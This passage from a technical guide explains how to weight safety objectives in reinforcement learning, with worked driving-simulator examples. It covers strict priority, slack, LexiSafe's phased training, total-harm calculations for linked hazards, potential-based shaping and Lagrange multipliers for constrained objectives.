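In the table above, one large weight in an ordinary weighted sum can imitate strict priority. If each tile earns one point and each grass step loses one, Q scores 180 and S scores 250 minus the collision penalty. Any penalty above 70 points for S's one collision makes Q the best policy, as strict priority does.

To generalise, let W be the weight on a violation of the higher rule. Compare the best policy that keeps the rule with any policy that breaks it. Suppose that breaking it gains at most B points on the lower objectives and raises the probability of a violation by at least e. The total score then changes by at most

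B − W × e

which is negative whenever W is greater than B/e.

If B is 50 points and e is 0.01, the weight has to exceed 5,000. With a weight of 4,000, the extra risk subtracts 40 points on average, so a policy that gains the full 50 has a net gain of 10. With a weight of 6,000, the risk subtracts 60 points, and the same policy has a net loss of 10.

The points gained from a lapse and the increase in the probability of a violation have to be measured over the same period. In a run ten times as long, a single lapse might allow a shortcut worth 500 points and still add only 0.01 to that probability. The weight would then have to exceed 500 / 0.01, or 50,000.

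The weights also grow quickly with the number of levels. Suppose a middle rule has a weight of about 5,000, set as above, and the designer adds a more important rule. Breaking the top rule might now gain 50 points on the task and also avoid a violation of the middle rule that would otherwise be certain, worth 5,000. With e still at 0.01, the top weight has to exceed 5,050/0.01 = 505,000. A fourth level would need a weight of about 51 million.

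### When no finite weight works

The bound B/e is useless if e can be arbitrarily small. Suppose s, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a car follows the one ahead. Following more closely earns 50 × s points and raises the probability of a collision by 0.01 × s². At s = 1, the car gains 50 points for an added risk of 0.01, as before. At s = 0.1, it gains 5 points for an added risk of 0.0001, which is ten times as many points per unit of risk.

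For weights of 2,500 or more, the best value of s is 2,500/W:

| Weight | Best s | Added probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.000025 |
| 500,000 | 0.005 | 0.00000025 |

No finite weight reduces the added risk to zero, so none reproduces strict priority exactly. But each tenfold increase in the weight cuts the added risk by a factor of 100, which may be enough in practice.

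A very small e doesn't always cause this problem. If the added risk were 0.01 × s instead, each point gained would add the same risk at every distance, and any weight above 5,000 would stop the car from following closely at all. The weight only has to exceed the largest ratio of gain to added risk among the available policies, and B/e is a safe upper estimate of that ratio.

Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues prove a similar result for single decisions in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022). For each action that breaks a higher-ranked constraint, they divide the value it gains on the current objective by the size of the violation. If the multiplier is at least as large as the largest of these ratios, no action that breaks the constraint scores higher than the best action that respects it.

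A finite weight also fails if B has no upper limit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies a simulated agent that can work on its own task or earn 3 points by bringing water to a thirsty person. Neglecting the person carries a fixed penalty. The agent prefers neglect once its task earns more than 3 points plus the penalty, so a penalty of 10 fails above 13 points and a penalty of 1,000 fails above 1,003. If the agent's values for its actions always lie between −M and M, a penalty above 2M is enough. This is the B/e bound with B = 2M, the largest possible gain, and e = 1, since the forbidden action is certain to break the rule.

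For unlimited rewards, Balogh uses a veto, which removes forbidden actions before the agent compares the rest. If every action is forbidden, the agent chooses among the least harmful. Balogh also describes a score that achieves the same priority with finite numbers. It converts each action's value to a number between 0 and 1, then adds 1 if the action is permitted, so every permitted action scores higher than every forbidden one. Both methods depend on classifying the actions correctly, and neither is a weighted sum of rewards.

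### A sufficient weight can still fail in training

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried to find a suitable safety weight automatically in *Safety embedding*. They trained a simulated car with a method that puts safety first by adjusting the safety weight during training. With the task weight fixed at 1, the safety weight settled at an average of 5.7 over three training runs. They then trained new cars from scratch on the same road with the safety weight fixed at 5.7.

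| | Safety-first training | Fixed weight of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a crash | 98.7% | 100% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.7% | 0% |
| Average speed | 20.8 km/h | 7.5 km/h |

The new cars drove so slowly that they ran out of time. Their safety scores suggest that too large a weight was not the cause. The safety score rewards a car for staying in the centre of the right-hand lane and penalises it for driving below 20 km/h. The reported averages imply that the original cars earned about 0.3 safety points per step and the slow ones about 0.1. The original cars therefore did better on both the task and this measure of safety, so their total would have been higher at any positive weights.

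Mayoral-Macau and colleagues suggest that training settled at a local optimum. They plan to increase the penalty for low speed, because a car at 10 km/h loses 0.35 points per step but can gain up to 0.625 by keeping to its lane. When they used the same weight of 5.7 on a harder road, the cars avoided crashes and reached the goal in 98% of runs. But the cars did not keep to the right-hand lane, which has little effect on a safety score that drops by 2,000 points for a crash. Combining a severe hazard and a minor rule in one score created a second weighting problem within the safety objective.

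### LexiSafe: training one objective at a time

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy in phases instead of relying on one large weight. The method learns only from recorded behaviour. The designer ranks the safety costs and sets a limit for each. Training reduces the most important cost first, then the next, and optimises the task reward last.

In each phase, the policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more emphasis on some than on others. Separate networks estimate how each action's future cost compares with the average for its situation. With the settings Yang and colleagues used, an action with an expected cost 2 points below average gets about 7.4 times the emphasis of an average action, and one 2 points above average gets about 0.14 times. In the last phase, actions with a high expected reward get more emphasis instead.

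All of LexiSafe's phases train the same policy network, so the reward phase could undo what the network learned in the safety phases. To prevent this, the reward phase's objective also subtracts each safety cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight. LexiSafe therefore trains for safety first but finishes with a weighted score. It is designed to keep each cost below its limit rather than as low as possible, which makes it a thresholded form of strict priority.

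Yang and colleagues first tested a version with one safety cost on 12 simulated robot tasks. They trained it five times per task and tested it on 250 runs. The table compares it with the two other methods that stayed within the cost limit on every task. Both columns are averages, with costs given as fractions of the limit.

| Method | Reward, 5 Safety Gymnasium tasks | Cost | Reward, 7 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | Cost |
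|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

LexiSafe had the highest reward but also used much more of the permitted cost than the other two methods. It did best if any cost below the limit is equally acceptable, but the others did better on average if fewer violations are always better, as strict priority without a threshold would require.

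### Crash first or speed first

Yang and colleagues tested training with multiple safety costs in the driving simulator MetaDrive, using one cost for crashes and another for speed. They trained one version with crashes ranked first and another with speed ranked first. In the crash-first version, the crash cost fell first, while the speed cost stayed relatively high. The speed cost then fell while the crash cost stayed within its limit. Finally, the reward rose while both costs stayed within their limits. The speed-first version reduced the two costs in the opposite order.

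The results confirm that the order controls what the system learns first. They are weaker evidence of how it resolves a conflict, because both costs could meet their limits together. A harder test would set limits that no policy can meet at the same time, then check whether the lower-ranked cost is the one that exceeds its limit.

Yang and colleagues also compared LexiSafe with training on all the objectives at once, using a flat weighted score equal to the reward minus the weighted costs. They fixed the speed weight at 1 and tried crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. None produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations. They plot these results as curves, without a table of final costs.

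This is good evidence that a simple sweep of weights can fail where phased training succeeds, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the ranking. LexiSafe also had limits and adjustable weights, which the flat score lacked, and the sweep kept the speed weight at 1. LexiSafe found a policy that met both limits using the same recordings, so a large enough crash weight should at least have reduced crashes if training had worked well. Multiplying a cost by 5,000 may have made training harder, because the emphasis on each action grows exponentially with its score. Training with LexiSafe's limits and adjustable weights but no phases would show how much the ranking contributes.

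The theoretical safety guarantee is also limited to the policy at the end of the safety phase. Yang and colleagues prove that this policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by no more than an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. For the final policy, after the reward phase, they bound only the loss of reward, so the evidence that it remains safe comes from experiments. They also assume that the recordings contain enough safe behaviour to learn from.

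### The case against strict priority

Strict priority may leave lower objectives with no influence. They matter only when several policies tie on the objectives above them, and exact ties are rare when the top objective is a continuous quantity such as expected harm. For example, if driving 1 km/h slower always reduces expected harm slightly, a car whose top objective is to minimize expected harm will slow down until it stops.

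Estimation errors make this worse. Suppose a network estimates the collision rates of policies P, Q and R as 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 per 100 cars, when the true rates are all zero. Strict priority then selects R, which drives on the grass twice as much as the others. Alcaraz gives the example of two actions with estimated values of 0.999 and 0.998. The difference may exist only because training has not quite finished, but strict priority still rules out the second action, whatever its other merits.

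A very large weight has the same weakness. Suppose a policy breaks the top rule in 1% of runs and the designer tests it on 100 runs. Chance alone will typically move the measured rate by about one percentage point. With a weight of 5,000, that changes the score by 50 points, as much as all the lower objectives together were worth in the earlier example.

### Thresholds and permitted slack

One remedy is to set a fixed threshold for the top objective and treat all policies that meet it as equally good on that objective. If the threshold is one collision per 10,000 cars passed, a policy with half that rate gets no extra credit, and the designer compares the policies that qualify on the next objective. The designer also needs a fallback in case no policy meets the threshold, such as choosing the policy with the lowest collision rate.

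The permitted slack is measured from the best result the system can achieve. If the lowest possible violation rate is 2% and the slack is half a percentage point, every policy with a violation rate of up to 2.5% stays in consideration. At least one policy always qualifies, but the accepted rate may be higher than the designer would like.

Alcaraz applies slack to the choice of a single action:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
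|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Strict priority selects a. With a slack of 0.3, both a and c remain, and the agent selects c for its higher reward. It would accept c's extra violations even if c's reward were 10.01 instead of 15, because it selects the highest reward within the margin, however small the gain. It would reject an option with 0.31 expected violations, just outside the margin, whatever its reward.

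Slack can also add up if the system uses it at every step. To keep the total within the limit, Wray and colleagues multiply the total permitted loss by (1 − γ) to get a safe allowance for each decision, where γ is the weight of each step's results relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.99 and a total slack of 10 points, each decision may give up 0.1 points.

One experiment tested slack on a real robot in a house. The robot's objectives, in order of priority, were to spend time in a room it had to monitor, to stay out of another area, and to reach a goal quickly. Without slack, the robot favoured monitoring and took a penalty for entering the area it should have avoided. With slack on the monitoring objective, it went around that area. In simulations with several different rankings, more slack on the higher objectives generally improved performance on the lower ones and reduced it on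 the higher ones.

### A flexible alternative

A designer can also let objectives trade against each other but make large losses increasingly expensive. For example, the score for each objective might be

1 − e^(−x)

where x is the gain on that objective, or the loss if x is negative, and e is 2.718 rather than the added risk above. A gain of 1 then scores 0.63 and a gain of 3 scores 0.95, while a loss of 1 scores −1.72 and a loss of 3 scores −19.1. If the system adds one task score and one safety score, the task can never contribute more than 1 point. No task gain can therefore make up for a safety loss above about 0.69, but smaller losses remain open to trade. The curve puts a ceiling on B.

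In BreakableBottles, a common toy problem for agents meant to avoid side effects, an agent with a conservative trade-off of this kind solved the problem more quickly than one that had to reach a safety threshold before improving its performance. This supports the objection that fixed thresholds can be needlessly rigid. But this is only one toy problem, and the advantage was faster learning, so the result gives little reason to let an agent accept more risk of a hazard such as hitting a pedestrian in exchange for better performance.

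Designers can also combine the two approaches by ranking safety objectives strictly above task objectives and using a curve like this one to trade off the safety objectives against each other. A large reduction in chuckhole hits could then make up for a small increase in grass driving, but no amount of extra track could make up for an increase in either.

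## Setting weights when one hazard causes another

If testing shows that collisions push the car into potholes, each collision does more harm than the crash alone. A system that predicts the pothole hits already avoids collisions partly because of them, so raising the collision weight to account for the extra harm would count those hits twice.

The direct harm of a violation is the harm it does by itself. Its total harm also includes the expected harm of the violations it causes. A designer can use these two quantities to set weights in four steps:

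1. List the direct harm of each kind of violation.
2. Estimate how many extra violations of each kind one violation causes.
3. Calculate the total harm of each kind of violation.
4. Work out which of the consequences the system fails to foresee, and add their harm to the weight.

This procedure is a derivation that has not been tested. Kazantzidis and colleagues give no rule for weighting linked hazards and did not train a car with weights calculated from total harms. The weights it produces are therefore starting values that still have to pass the acceptance test.

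### Listing direct harms

Direct harms are judgements about how bad each event is, on whatever scale the designer chooses. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney shows how to draw out such judgements by asking whether it is worth $30 million to reduce the yearly chance that an offshore platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A manager who would pay at most that much values avoiding one failure at $30 million / 0.001, or $30 billion.

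The manager's figure probably includes the spill, the injuries and the lost production that would follow a failure, so it measures total harm. To get the direct harm, the designer has to ask about an event with no further effects, such as a collision after which the car continues in its lane. Otherwise the consequences are counted twice, here and in the next step.

In the example below, a collision has a direct harm of 10, a chuckhole hit 4 and a grass event 1. A grass event is one trip off the road, however long it lasts. If the training score counts steps on the grass and a typical trip lasts five steps, a harm of 1 per event becomes a weight of 0.2 per step.

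### Estimating what each violation causes

Suppose tests give these average numbers of extra violations:

| One of these | Causes this many collisions | Chuckhole hits | Grass events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chuckhole hit | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass event | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers must count only violations that would not have happened otherwise. In the invented log used earlier to test for carry-over, switching off the push removed 38 chuckhole hits across 160 collisions, or about 0.24 extra hits per collision.

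The table also covers only the immediate links. If a collision pushes the car into a chuckhole and a second car then hits the first, the second collision belongs in the chuckhole row. Each entry is an average, and a caused violation is counted as equally harmful to any other of its kind. If chuckhole hits just after a crash are much milder because the car is barely moving, the designer should give them their own row and a lower direct harm.

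### Calculating total harm

The total harm of a violation is its direct harm plus the total harm of everything it causes:

H = h + MH

Here h is the list of direct harms, H is the list of total harms and M is the table above. For the three hazards, this means

- collision: H = 10 + 0.3 × (chuckhole total) + 0.5 × (grass total)
- chuckhole hit: H = 4 + 0.1 × (collision total)
- grass event: H = 1

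The total for a collision depends on the total for a chuckhole hit and vice versa, so the designer has to solve the equations together. One way is to start from the direct harms and keep recalculating:

| Round | Collision | Chuckhole hit | Grass event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 11.70 | 5.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 12.00 | 5.17 | 1 |
| 3 | 12.05 | 5.20 | 1 |
| Final | 12.06 | 5.21 | 1 |

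Carry-over adds about 21% to the harm of a collision and about 30% to the harm of a chuckhole hit. The smaller hazard has the larger percentage increase because it sometimes causes a much more serious one.

The estimates of such links therefore need the most care. If a chuckhole hit caused 0.2 collisions instead of 0.1, its total harm would rise from 5.2 to 6.5. An error of 0.1 in the number of chuckhole hits per collision would change a collision's total harm by only about 0.5, or 4%. The designer's uncertainty about a collision's direct harm is likely to matter more.

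The rounds settle only if the chains of violations die out. Here a collision leads through a chuckhole to another collision 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 times on average, so the chains die out quickly. If a collision caused two chuckhole hits and each hit caused half a collision, every collision would lead to another one on average, and the total would grow without limit. A real run ends, so in that case the designer would do better to count the violations up to the end of the run than to use the formula.

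### Counting consequences twice

If we followed 100 collisions and everything they caused, we would count about 103 collisions (including the original 100), 31 chuckhole hits and 52 grass events. Their direct harms add up to 1,030 + 124 + 52 = 1,206, or 12.06 per original collision. This sum already includes the consequences because each later violation is counted as a separate event.

A system that predicts the whole sequence and loses points for every violation in it therefore needs only the direct harms as weights. If the designer uses the total harms instead, the system loses about 1,460 points for the same events, or 14.6 per original collision. The collision weight already includes the average harm from chuckhole hits, so the system loses points for that harm again when a hit occurs.

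If a system predicts events only up to the collision, the collision's weight must instead equal the total harm, because nothing else in the system's decision represents the consequences.

| What the system foresees | Collision weight | Effective penalty for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| All consequences | 10 (direct harm) | 12.1 |
| All consequences | 12.1 (total harm) | 14.6 |
| No consequences | 10 (direct harm) | 10 |
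| No consequences | 12.1 (total harm) | 12.1 |

A grass event has a weight of 1, so the last column also gives the number of grass events the system would accept to avoid one collision. That number should be about 12. If avoiding a collision required 11 grass events, the short-sighted system with direct-harm weights would wrongly choose the collision. If it required 14, the far-sighted system with total-harm weights would wrongly choose the grass events.

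When the designer tests a finished system, the score should use direct harms, whatever the system's horizon. The test log already contains every later violation, so using total harms would count those violations twice.

### Matching the weights to the horizon

Most systems foresee some consequences and miss others. Let U be a table like M that contains only the caused violations the system fails to foresee. The weights should then be

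w = h + UH

The weights equal the direct harms if the system predicts every link (U = 0) and the total harms if it predicts none (U = M). The formula assumes that the system either predicts a given link or doesn't, so it is only approximate when a long chain extends past the horizon.

In the driving study, the planner looks 15 steps ahead. If the car has to start steering 10 steps before a collision to avoid it, the last plan made in time includes only the 5 steps after the crash. Later plans include more of the aftermath, but by then the car can no longer avoid the collision.

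Suppose that within those 5 steps a collision typically causes 0.2 of its 0.3 chuckhole hits and 0.4 of its 0.5 grass events. Suppose also that the collisions caused by chuckhole hits always come too late for the planner, because another car has to catch up first. The system then misses 0.1 chuckhole hits and 0.1 grass events per collision, and 0.1 collisions per chuckhole hit. The weights are

- collision: 10 + 0.1 × 5.21 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.6
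- chuckhole hit: 4 + 0.1 × 12.06 = 5.2
- grass event: 1

The collision weight hardly changes, because the planner already accounts for most of a collision's effects. The chuckhole weight needs the full correction, even though hitting a chuckhole is less serious. Raising only the collision weight, because collisions seem to cause the problem, would be the wrong adjustment.

Training can also understate the later consequences of a hazard. Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. At 0.99, a pothole hit 50 steps after a collision counts for about 61% of its weight, and at 0.95 it counts for 8%. Some simulators also end the run at the first crash. A system trained in one of these never experiences what follows a collision, so its collision weight has to account for all the later consequences.

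### Short clips and the most severe reason

In preference learning, clip length also limits what the reward model can learn about consequences. The driving study used 20-step clips. If the car hits a pothole 5 steps after a collision, about three-quarters of the clips that show the collision also show the pothole hit. With a gap of 10 steps, half of them show both, and with a gap of 20 steps, none do.

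When a clip shows both hazards, the label can omit the second one because the labelling rule counts only the most severe reason. With a car weight of 0.98, a clip with a collision has a target score 3.89 points lower than a safe clip, whether or not the car then hits a pothole.

The reward model adds up a score for each step, so it might still penalise the hit because of what it learned from other clips. Suppose a chuckhole hit also has a weight of 0.98, and that clips with a collision, a chuckhole hit or both are equally common. The labels imply a penalty of 3.89 in each case, but two penalties of 3.89 add up to 7.78 when both occur. The best fit under the Bradley–Terry formula reduces each penalty to about 3.2, so the rule lowers the penalty for every collision and every chuckhole hit, including those that happen alone.

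The reward model in the driving study also receives a memory of earlier steps, so it could learn to recognise a chuckhole hit that follows a collision and give it no penalty, which would match the labels perfectly. The planner would then predict the hit but ignore it, so the designer should count the hit as a missed consequence.

To avoid this, the program could record every hazard in a clip and add the target gaps together. With weights of 0.98 for cars and 0.95 for chuckholes, a clip with both would have a target gap of 3.89 + 2.94 = 6.83, which corresponds to a weight of 0.9989. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that combining reasons might give interesting results, but they kept the simpler rule, which is less work for the person labelling, and did not test an alternative.

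Justification weights must lie between 0.5 and 1, so the designer can't use total harms directly as weights but can use them to set the gaps. If each point of harm corresponds to a gap of 0.4, the direct harms give weights of 0.98 for a collision, 0.83 for a chuckhole hit and 0.60 for a grass event. Using total harms raises the collision weight to 0.99 and the chuckhole weight to 0.89. This conversion is only a rough guide, because the ratio between two gaps did not determine how the car drove in the experiments.

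People who label clips may also consider what a hazard leads to. Someone who knows that crashes tend to throw the car off course may already prefer a clip in which the car stays well clear of traffic. With DROPJ, this foresight can change which clip they prefer, but the strength of the label still depends only on the stated reason. If people rate how bad each clip is on a scale, their ratings may already include the consequences, so the designer should ask them whether they do before adding extra weight for them.

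### Shared causes and new risks

Safety engineers call failures dependent when they occur together more often than they would by chance. They distinguish cascading failures, in which one failure causes another, from common-cause failures, in which both have the same cause. Suppose a car has two brake circuits that each fail on 1 trip in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both circuits would fail on 1 trip in a million. If a fault in the shared pedal disables both on 1 trip in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often. This is a common-cause failure, because neither circuit damages the other.

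The table of causes should include carry-over, which is a cascading failure, but not correlations that come from a common cause. Suppose 0.3 chuckhole hits follow each collision only because the car was speeding. The true total harm of a collision is then 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. A designer who entered the 0.3 anyway would get about 12.1, and a short-sighted car with that weight would accept up to 12 grass events to prevent one collision. The extra weight would not prevent the chuckhole hits, because the car would still be speeding.

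Speeding can have its own row, with a direct harm of zero. If each stretch of speeding causes 0.02 extra collisions and 0.05 extra chuckhole hits, its total harm with the original figures is 0.02 × 12.06 + 0.05 × 5.21, or about 0.5. A system that predicts these collisions and chuckhole hits will slow down without a penalty for speeding, but one that doesn't predict them needs a weight of about 0.5 on each stretch.

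Competition between safety objectives is an example of what engineers and policy analysts call a risk–risk trade-off, where a measure that reduces one risk increases another. If the car steers wide of traffic and runs over more chuckholes, the extra hits result from avoiding collisions, so they don't belong in the collision row. Training already compares the collisions avoided with the chuckholes hit, as long as the system foresees both. A designer who lowered the collision weight to account for the extra hits would count them twice.

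### Extending the horizon

The designer can let the system look further ahead instead of adjusting the weights. Each hazard can then be weighted by its direct harm. This lets the system distinguish a collision that leads to a chuckhole from one that doesn't, whereas a total-harm weight penalizes both by the same average amount.

Looking further ahead requires reliable predictions. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried several horizons. Their preference-based methods worked best at 15 steps, while two methods trained on simpler labels worked best at 25. Clearing the simulator's memory every 50 steps also helped slightly, possibly because it stopped errors from building up. A planner that looks 50 steps ahead in a simulator like this might respond to predicted chuckhole hits that would never happen.

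Longer clips show more of what follows a collision, but they have a similar drawback. They also contain more mishaps, so labelling only the most severe reason leaves more of them unrecorded. A designer who lengthens the clips should also change the labelling rule.

A robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements may choose a move that is safe at that moment but leaves no safe way to complete the task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to address this after the policy has been trained. When an alarm signals a possible problem, the method compares a few candidate moves, taking into account how well each is likely to turn out. Across six test settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's.

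In a fetching task, the researchers also simulated a limited number of possible futures for the candidate moves, which reduced the cost further. They note that such simulations take a lot of computation and are only as reliable as the model that produces them. Their results support looking ahead as a remedy, but they vary widely, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task. The researchers did not compare looking ahead with changing the weights in training.

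### Merging hazards or dropping one

If two violations nearly always occur together, the designer can merge them into one. For example, the score could count a collision and everything in the next 20 steps as one crash, with a weight of about 12. This avoids estimating each link separately, but the score must not also penalise the chuckhole hits within those 20 steps.

When the hazards are merged, a crash carries the same penalty however the car behaves afterwards. Braking before the next chuckhole doesn't reduce that penalty, whereas with separate weights it would reduce the total by 4 points. Merging therefore suits hazards whose consequences the system can't influence, such as a push too sudden to correct.

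Other hazards matter only because of what they lead to. Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve others. In his example of an oil pipeline, following safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which helps prevent accidents. Preventing accidents protects lives and the environment and keeps the pipeline running, which affects costs and revenue. Keeney warns against scoring means objectives alongside fundamental ones, because that counts the same benefit twice.

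A pure means objective has no direct harm. Suppose chuckholes do no damage and matter only because they slow the car and lead to collisions. With the same links as before, the total harm of a chuckhole hit falls to about 1.1. A system that predicts the collisions needs no chuckhole weight, but one that doesn't predict them still needs a weight of about 1.1, so the designer can't safely drop a hazard just because it is a means. Keeney's rule works for a decision-maker who has already estimated the consequences of each option, which a planner with a short horizon has not done.

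Whether an objective is a means can also depend on who is deciding. According to a summary of Keeney's book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision may be a means in another. The team responsible for passenger safety may care about chuckholes only because they lead to collisions, while the fleet's owner also has to pay for damaged wheels.

Rewarding a means as if it were an end can distort behaviour as well as inflate a score. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is supposed to score goals but also gets a reward for reaching the ball. These smaller rewards can add up to more than the reward for a goal. In another example, a cyclist rewarded for keeping its balance on the way to a destination may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the destination risks a fall.

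### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping gives the system an early warning of later harm without counting that harm twice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it as a safe way to add extra rewards that speed up learning. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every situation the system can be in. For each move from one situation to the next, the system then receives an extra reward of

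γ × (potential after) − (potential before)

where γ is the discount factor.

For linked hazards, the potential can be the negative of the harm the designer expects to follow from the current situation. A car on a clear road has a potential of 0. A car that a chuckhole has just slowed has a potential of −1.2, because the designer expects 0.1 further collisions, each with a total harm of about 12. If we ignore the discount, the immediate penalty is 5.2, made up of 4 for hitting the chuckhole and 1.2 for the fall in potential. If the car gets back up to speed without being hit, its potential returns to 0 and it recovers the 1.2, leaving a final penalty equal to the direct harm of 4.

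Raising the chuckhole weight to 5.2 would produce the same immediate penalty as shaping, but the car would never get the 1.2 back. If another car did hit it, it would receive the collision penalty as well. With shaping, the added rewards cancel over the whole run because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

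Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged, and that any other added reward might change them unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures to rewards without this form. The circling cyclist would gain nothing from a potential-based reward, because it would lose in one part of the loop whatever it earned in another.

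The proof relies on a simple sum. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀ × (potential at the end) − (potential at the start)

as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The starting potential is the same for every policy, and in an endless run with a discount below 1 the end term shrinks to nothing, provided the potentials have a limit. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final situation to zero. Otherwise a run that stopped while the car was still stuck in a chuckhole would leave it with an extra penalty of 1.2 that it never recovered.

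The end term is useful for a short-horizon planner. All the plans it compares start from the same situation, so they differ only in their ordinary scores and in the potential where they end. A 15-step plan that ends with the car stuck in a chuckhole keeps the extra penalty of 1.2, while a plan in which the car has already recovered does not. The potential therefore adds only the harm beyond the horizon, and the designer doesn't have to estimate U separately. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites work from 2016 that used potentials to guide a planner about rewards beyond its horizon. The guarantee about the best policies doesn't cover the short-horizon planner's choices, but the designer wants those choices to change.

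Shaping also works with several hazards in a weighted sum. The designer can give each hazard its own potential, because a weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study shaping for rewards with a separate score for each objective.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy or that shaping will help. Bahrpeyma describes research in which adding the same constant to every potential improved learning in neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference. A poor estimate of future harm may also slow learning, and in a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, it can lead directly to worse choices. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not use shaping, so its effect on carry-over in their game is untested.

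### Repeating the estimates after retraining

The numbers in the table of causes depend on the policy as well as the car and the track. After a collision, a car that brakes hard may stop before the next chuckhole, while one that accelerates to make up lost time will probably hit it. Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that a robot's position may leave one policy with no safe way forward but cause no difficulty for another.

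New weights change the policy, so the designer has to estimate the links again after retraining. Suppose the retrained car learns to brake after a crash, which cuts chuckhole hits per collision from 0.3 to 0.1. The total harm of a collision then falls from 12.1 to 11.0, and that of a chuckhole hit from 5.2 to 5.1. A short-sighted system that kept the old weights would be slightly too cautious about collisions.

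Retraining can also change which consequences the planner misses. If the retrained car drives faster, it has to start steering around an obstacle earlier and from farther away. The planner's horizon, still 15 steps, may then cover less of what follows a collision.

Better driving also makes the links harder to measure. If the retrained car has only 20 collisions in testing and 6 of them cause a chuckhole hit, the estimated probability that a collision causes a chuckhole hit is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.1. The designer can collect more cases by starting simulated runs just before a collision, as long as these collisions resemble the ones the car has in normal driving.

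A designer who uses shaping also has to update the potentials. If they change during training, each extra reward has to use the old potential for the situation the car leaves and the new one for the situation it enters, so that the terms still cancel. Many methods store past experience and train on it again later. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer cancel if the program then updates only the second potential in a stored step. Recalculating both with the same current potential avoids this, but the training problem then changes slightly after every update.

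Repeating the estimates and retraining may not produce stable weights. A high collision weight might teach the car to brake after a crash, which lowers the estimated harm of a collision. The designer then lowers the weight, the retrained car no longer brakes after a crash, and the estimate rises again. In that case, the designer can test both versions on the same new tracks, add up the direct harm of every violation in the logs, and keep the weights of the version with the lower total, provided it also passes the acceptance test.

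## Setting limits and letting training adjust the weights

Weights calculated from total harms depend on estimates that change whenever the policy does. A designer can instead set a maximum acceptable violation rate for each hazard and let training adjust the weights to meet these limits. The goal is to find the policy with the highest task reward among those that meet every limit.

Researchers call this kind of problem a constrained Markov decision process. It specifies the situations a system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next situation, a task reward, a cost for each hazard, and a limit on each cost.

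### How a multiplier changes

Most methods turn the limits back into a weighted sum. For each hazard, they subtract

multiplier × (violation rate − limit)

from the task reward. While the multipliers stay fixed, the limits only add a constant to the score, so the best policy is the same as with ordinary weights. After each round of training, the program measures the violation rates and changes every multiplier:

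new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (violation rate − limit)

If the result is negative, the program sets it to zero. In the next round, the program gives more weight to hazards above their limits and less to those below. Under the own-rate guarantee, raising a hazard's multiplier can't raise that hazard's rate if training is perfect, but a rate may still rise for a while when several multipliers change together.

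Once a multiplier settles, its value is the rate at which task reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. If the collision multiplier ends at 10 points per percentage point, loosening the collision limit from 2% to 2.1% would gain about 1 point of task reward. A multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit slightly would gain nothing.

The multiplier reflects how hard a hazard is to avoid, not how bad it is. A deadly hazard that the car can easily avoid may end with a multiplier near zero, while a trivial one that is hard to avoid may end with a large one.

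### Two linked limits

Suppose the designer allows the car to hit at most 2% of the cars and 5% of the chuckholes it passes. With both multipliers at zero, the rates are 4% and 5.5%. Suppose also that changing the multipliers by one unit has these effects, in percentage points:

| Multiplier raised by 1 | Change in collision rate | Change in chuckhole rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.20 | −0.09 |
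| Chuckhole | −0.09 | −0.10 |

With a step size of 2, training proceeds as follows:

| Round | Collision multiplier | Chuckhole multiplier | Collision rate | Chuckhole rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 4.00% | 5.50% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.11% | 5.04% |
| 2 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.66% | 4.83% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.7 | 2.43% | 4.75% |
| 4 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 2.30% | 4.72% |
| 5 | 9.0 | 0 | 2.20% | 4.69% |
| Final | 10.0 | 0 | 2.00% | 4.60% |

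Both multipliers rise at first because both rates are too high. By the second round, the drop in collisions has helped bring the chuckhole rate below 5%, so the chuckhole multiplier starts to fall, reaching zero in the fifth round. In the end, the collision multiplier alone keeps both hazards within their limits.

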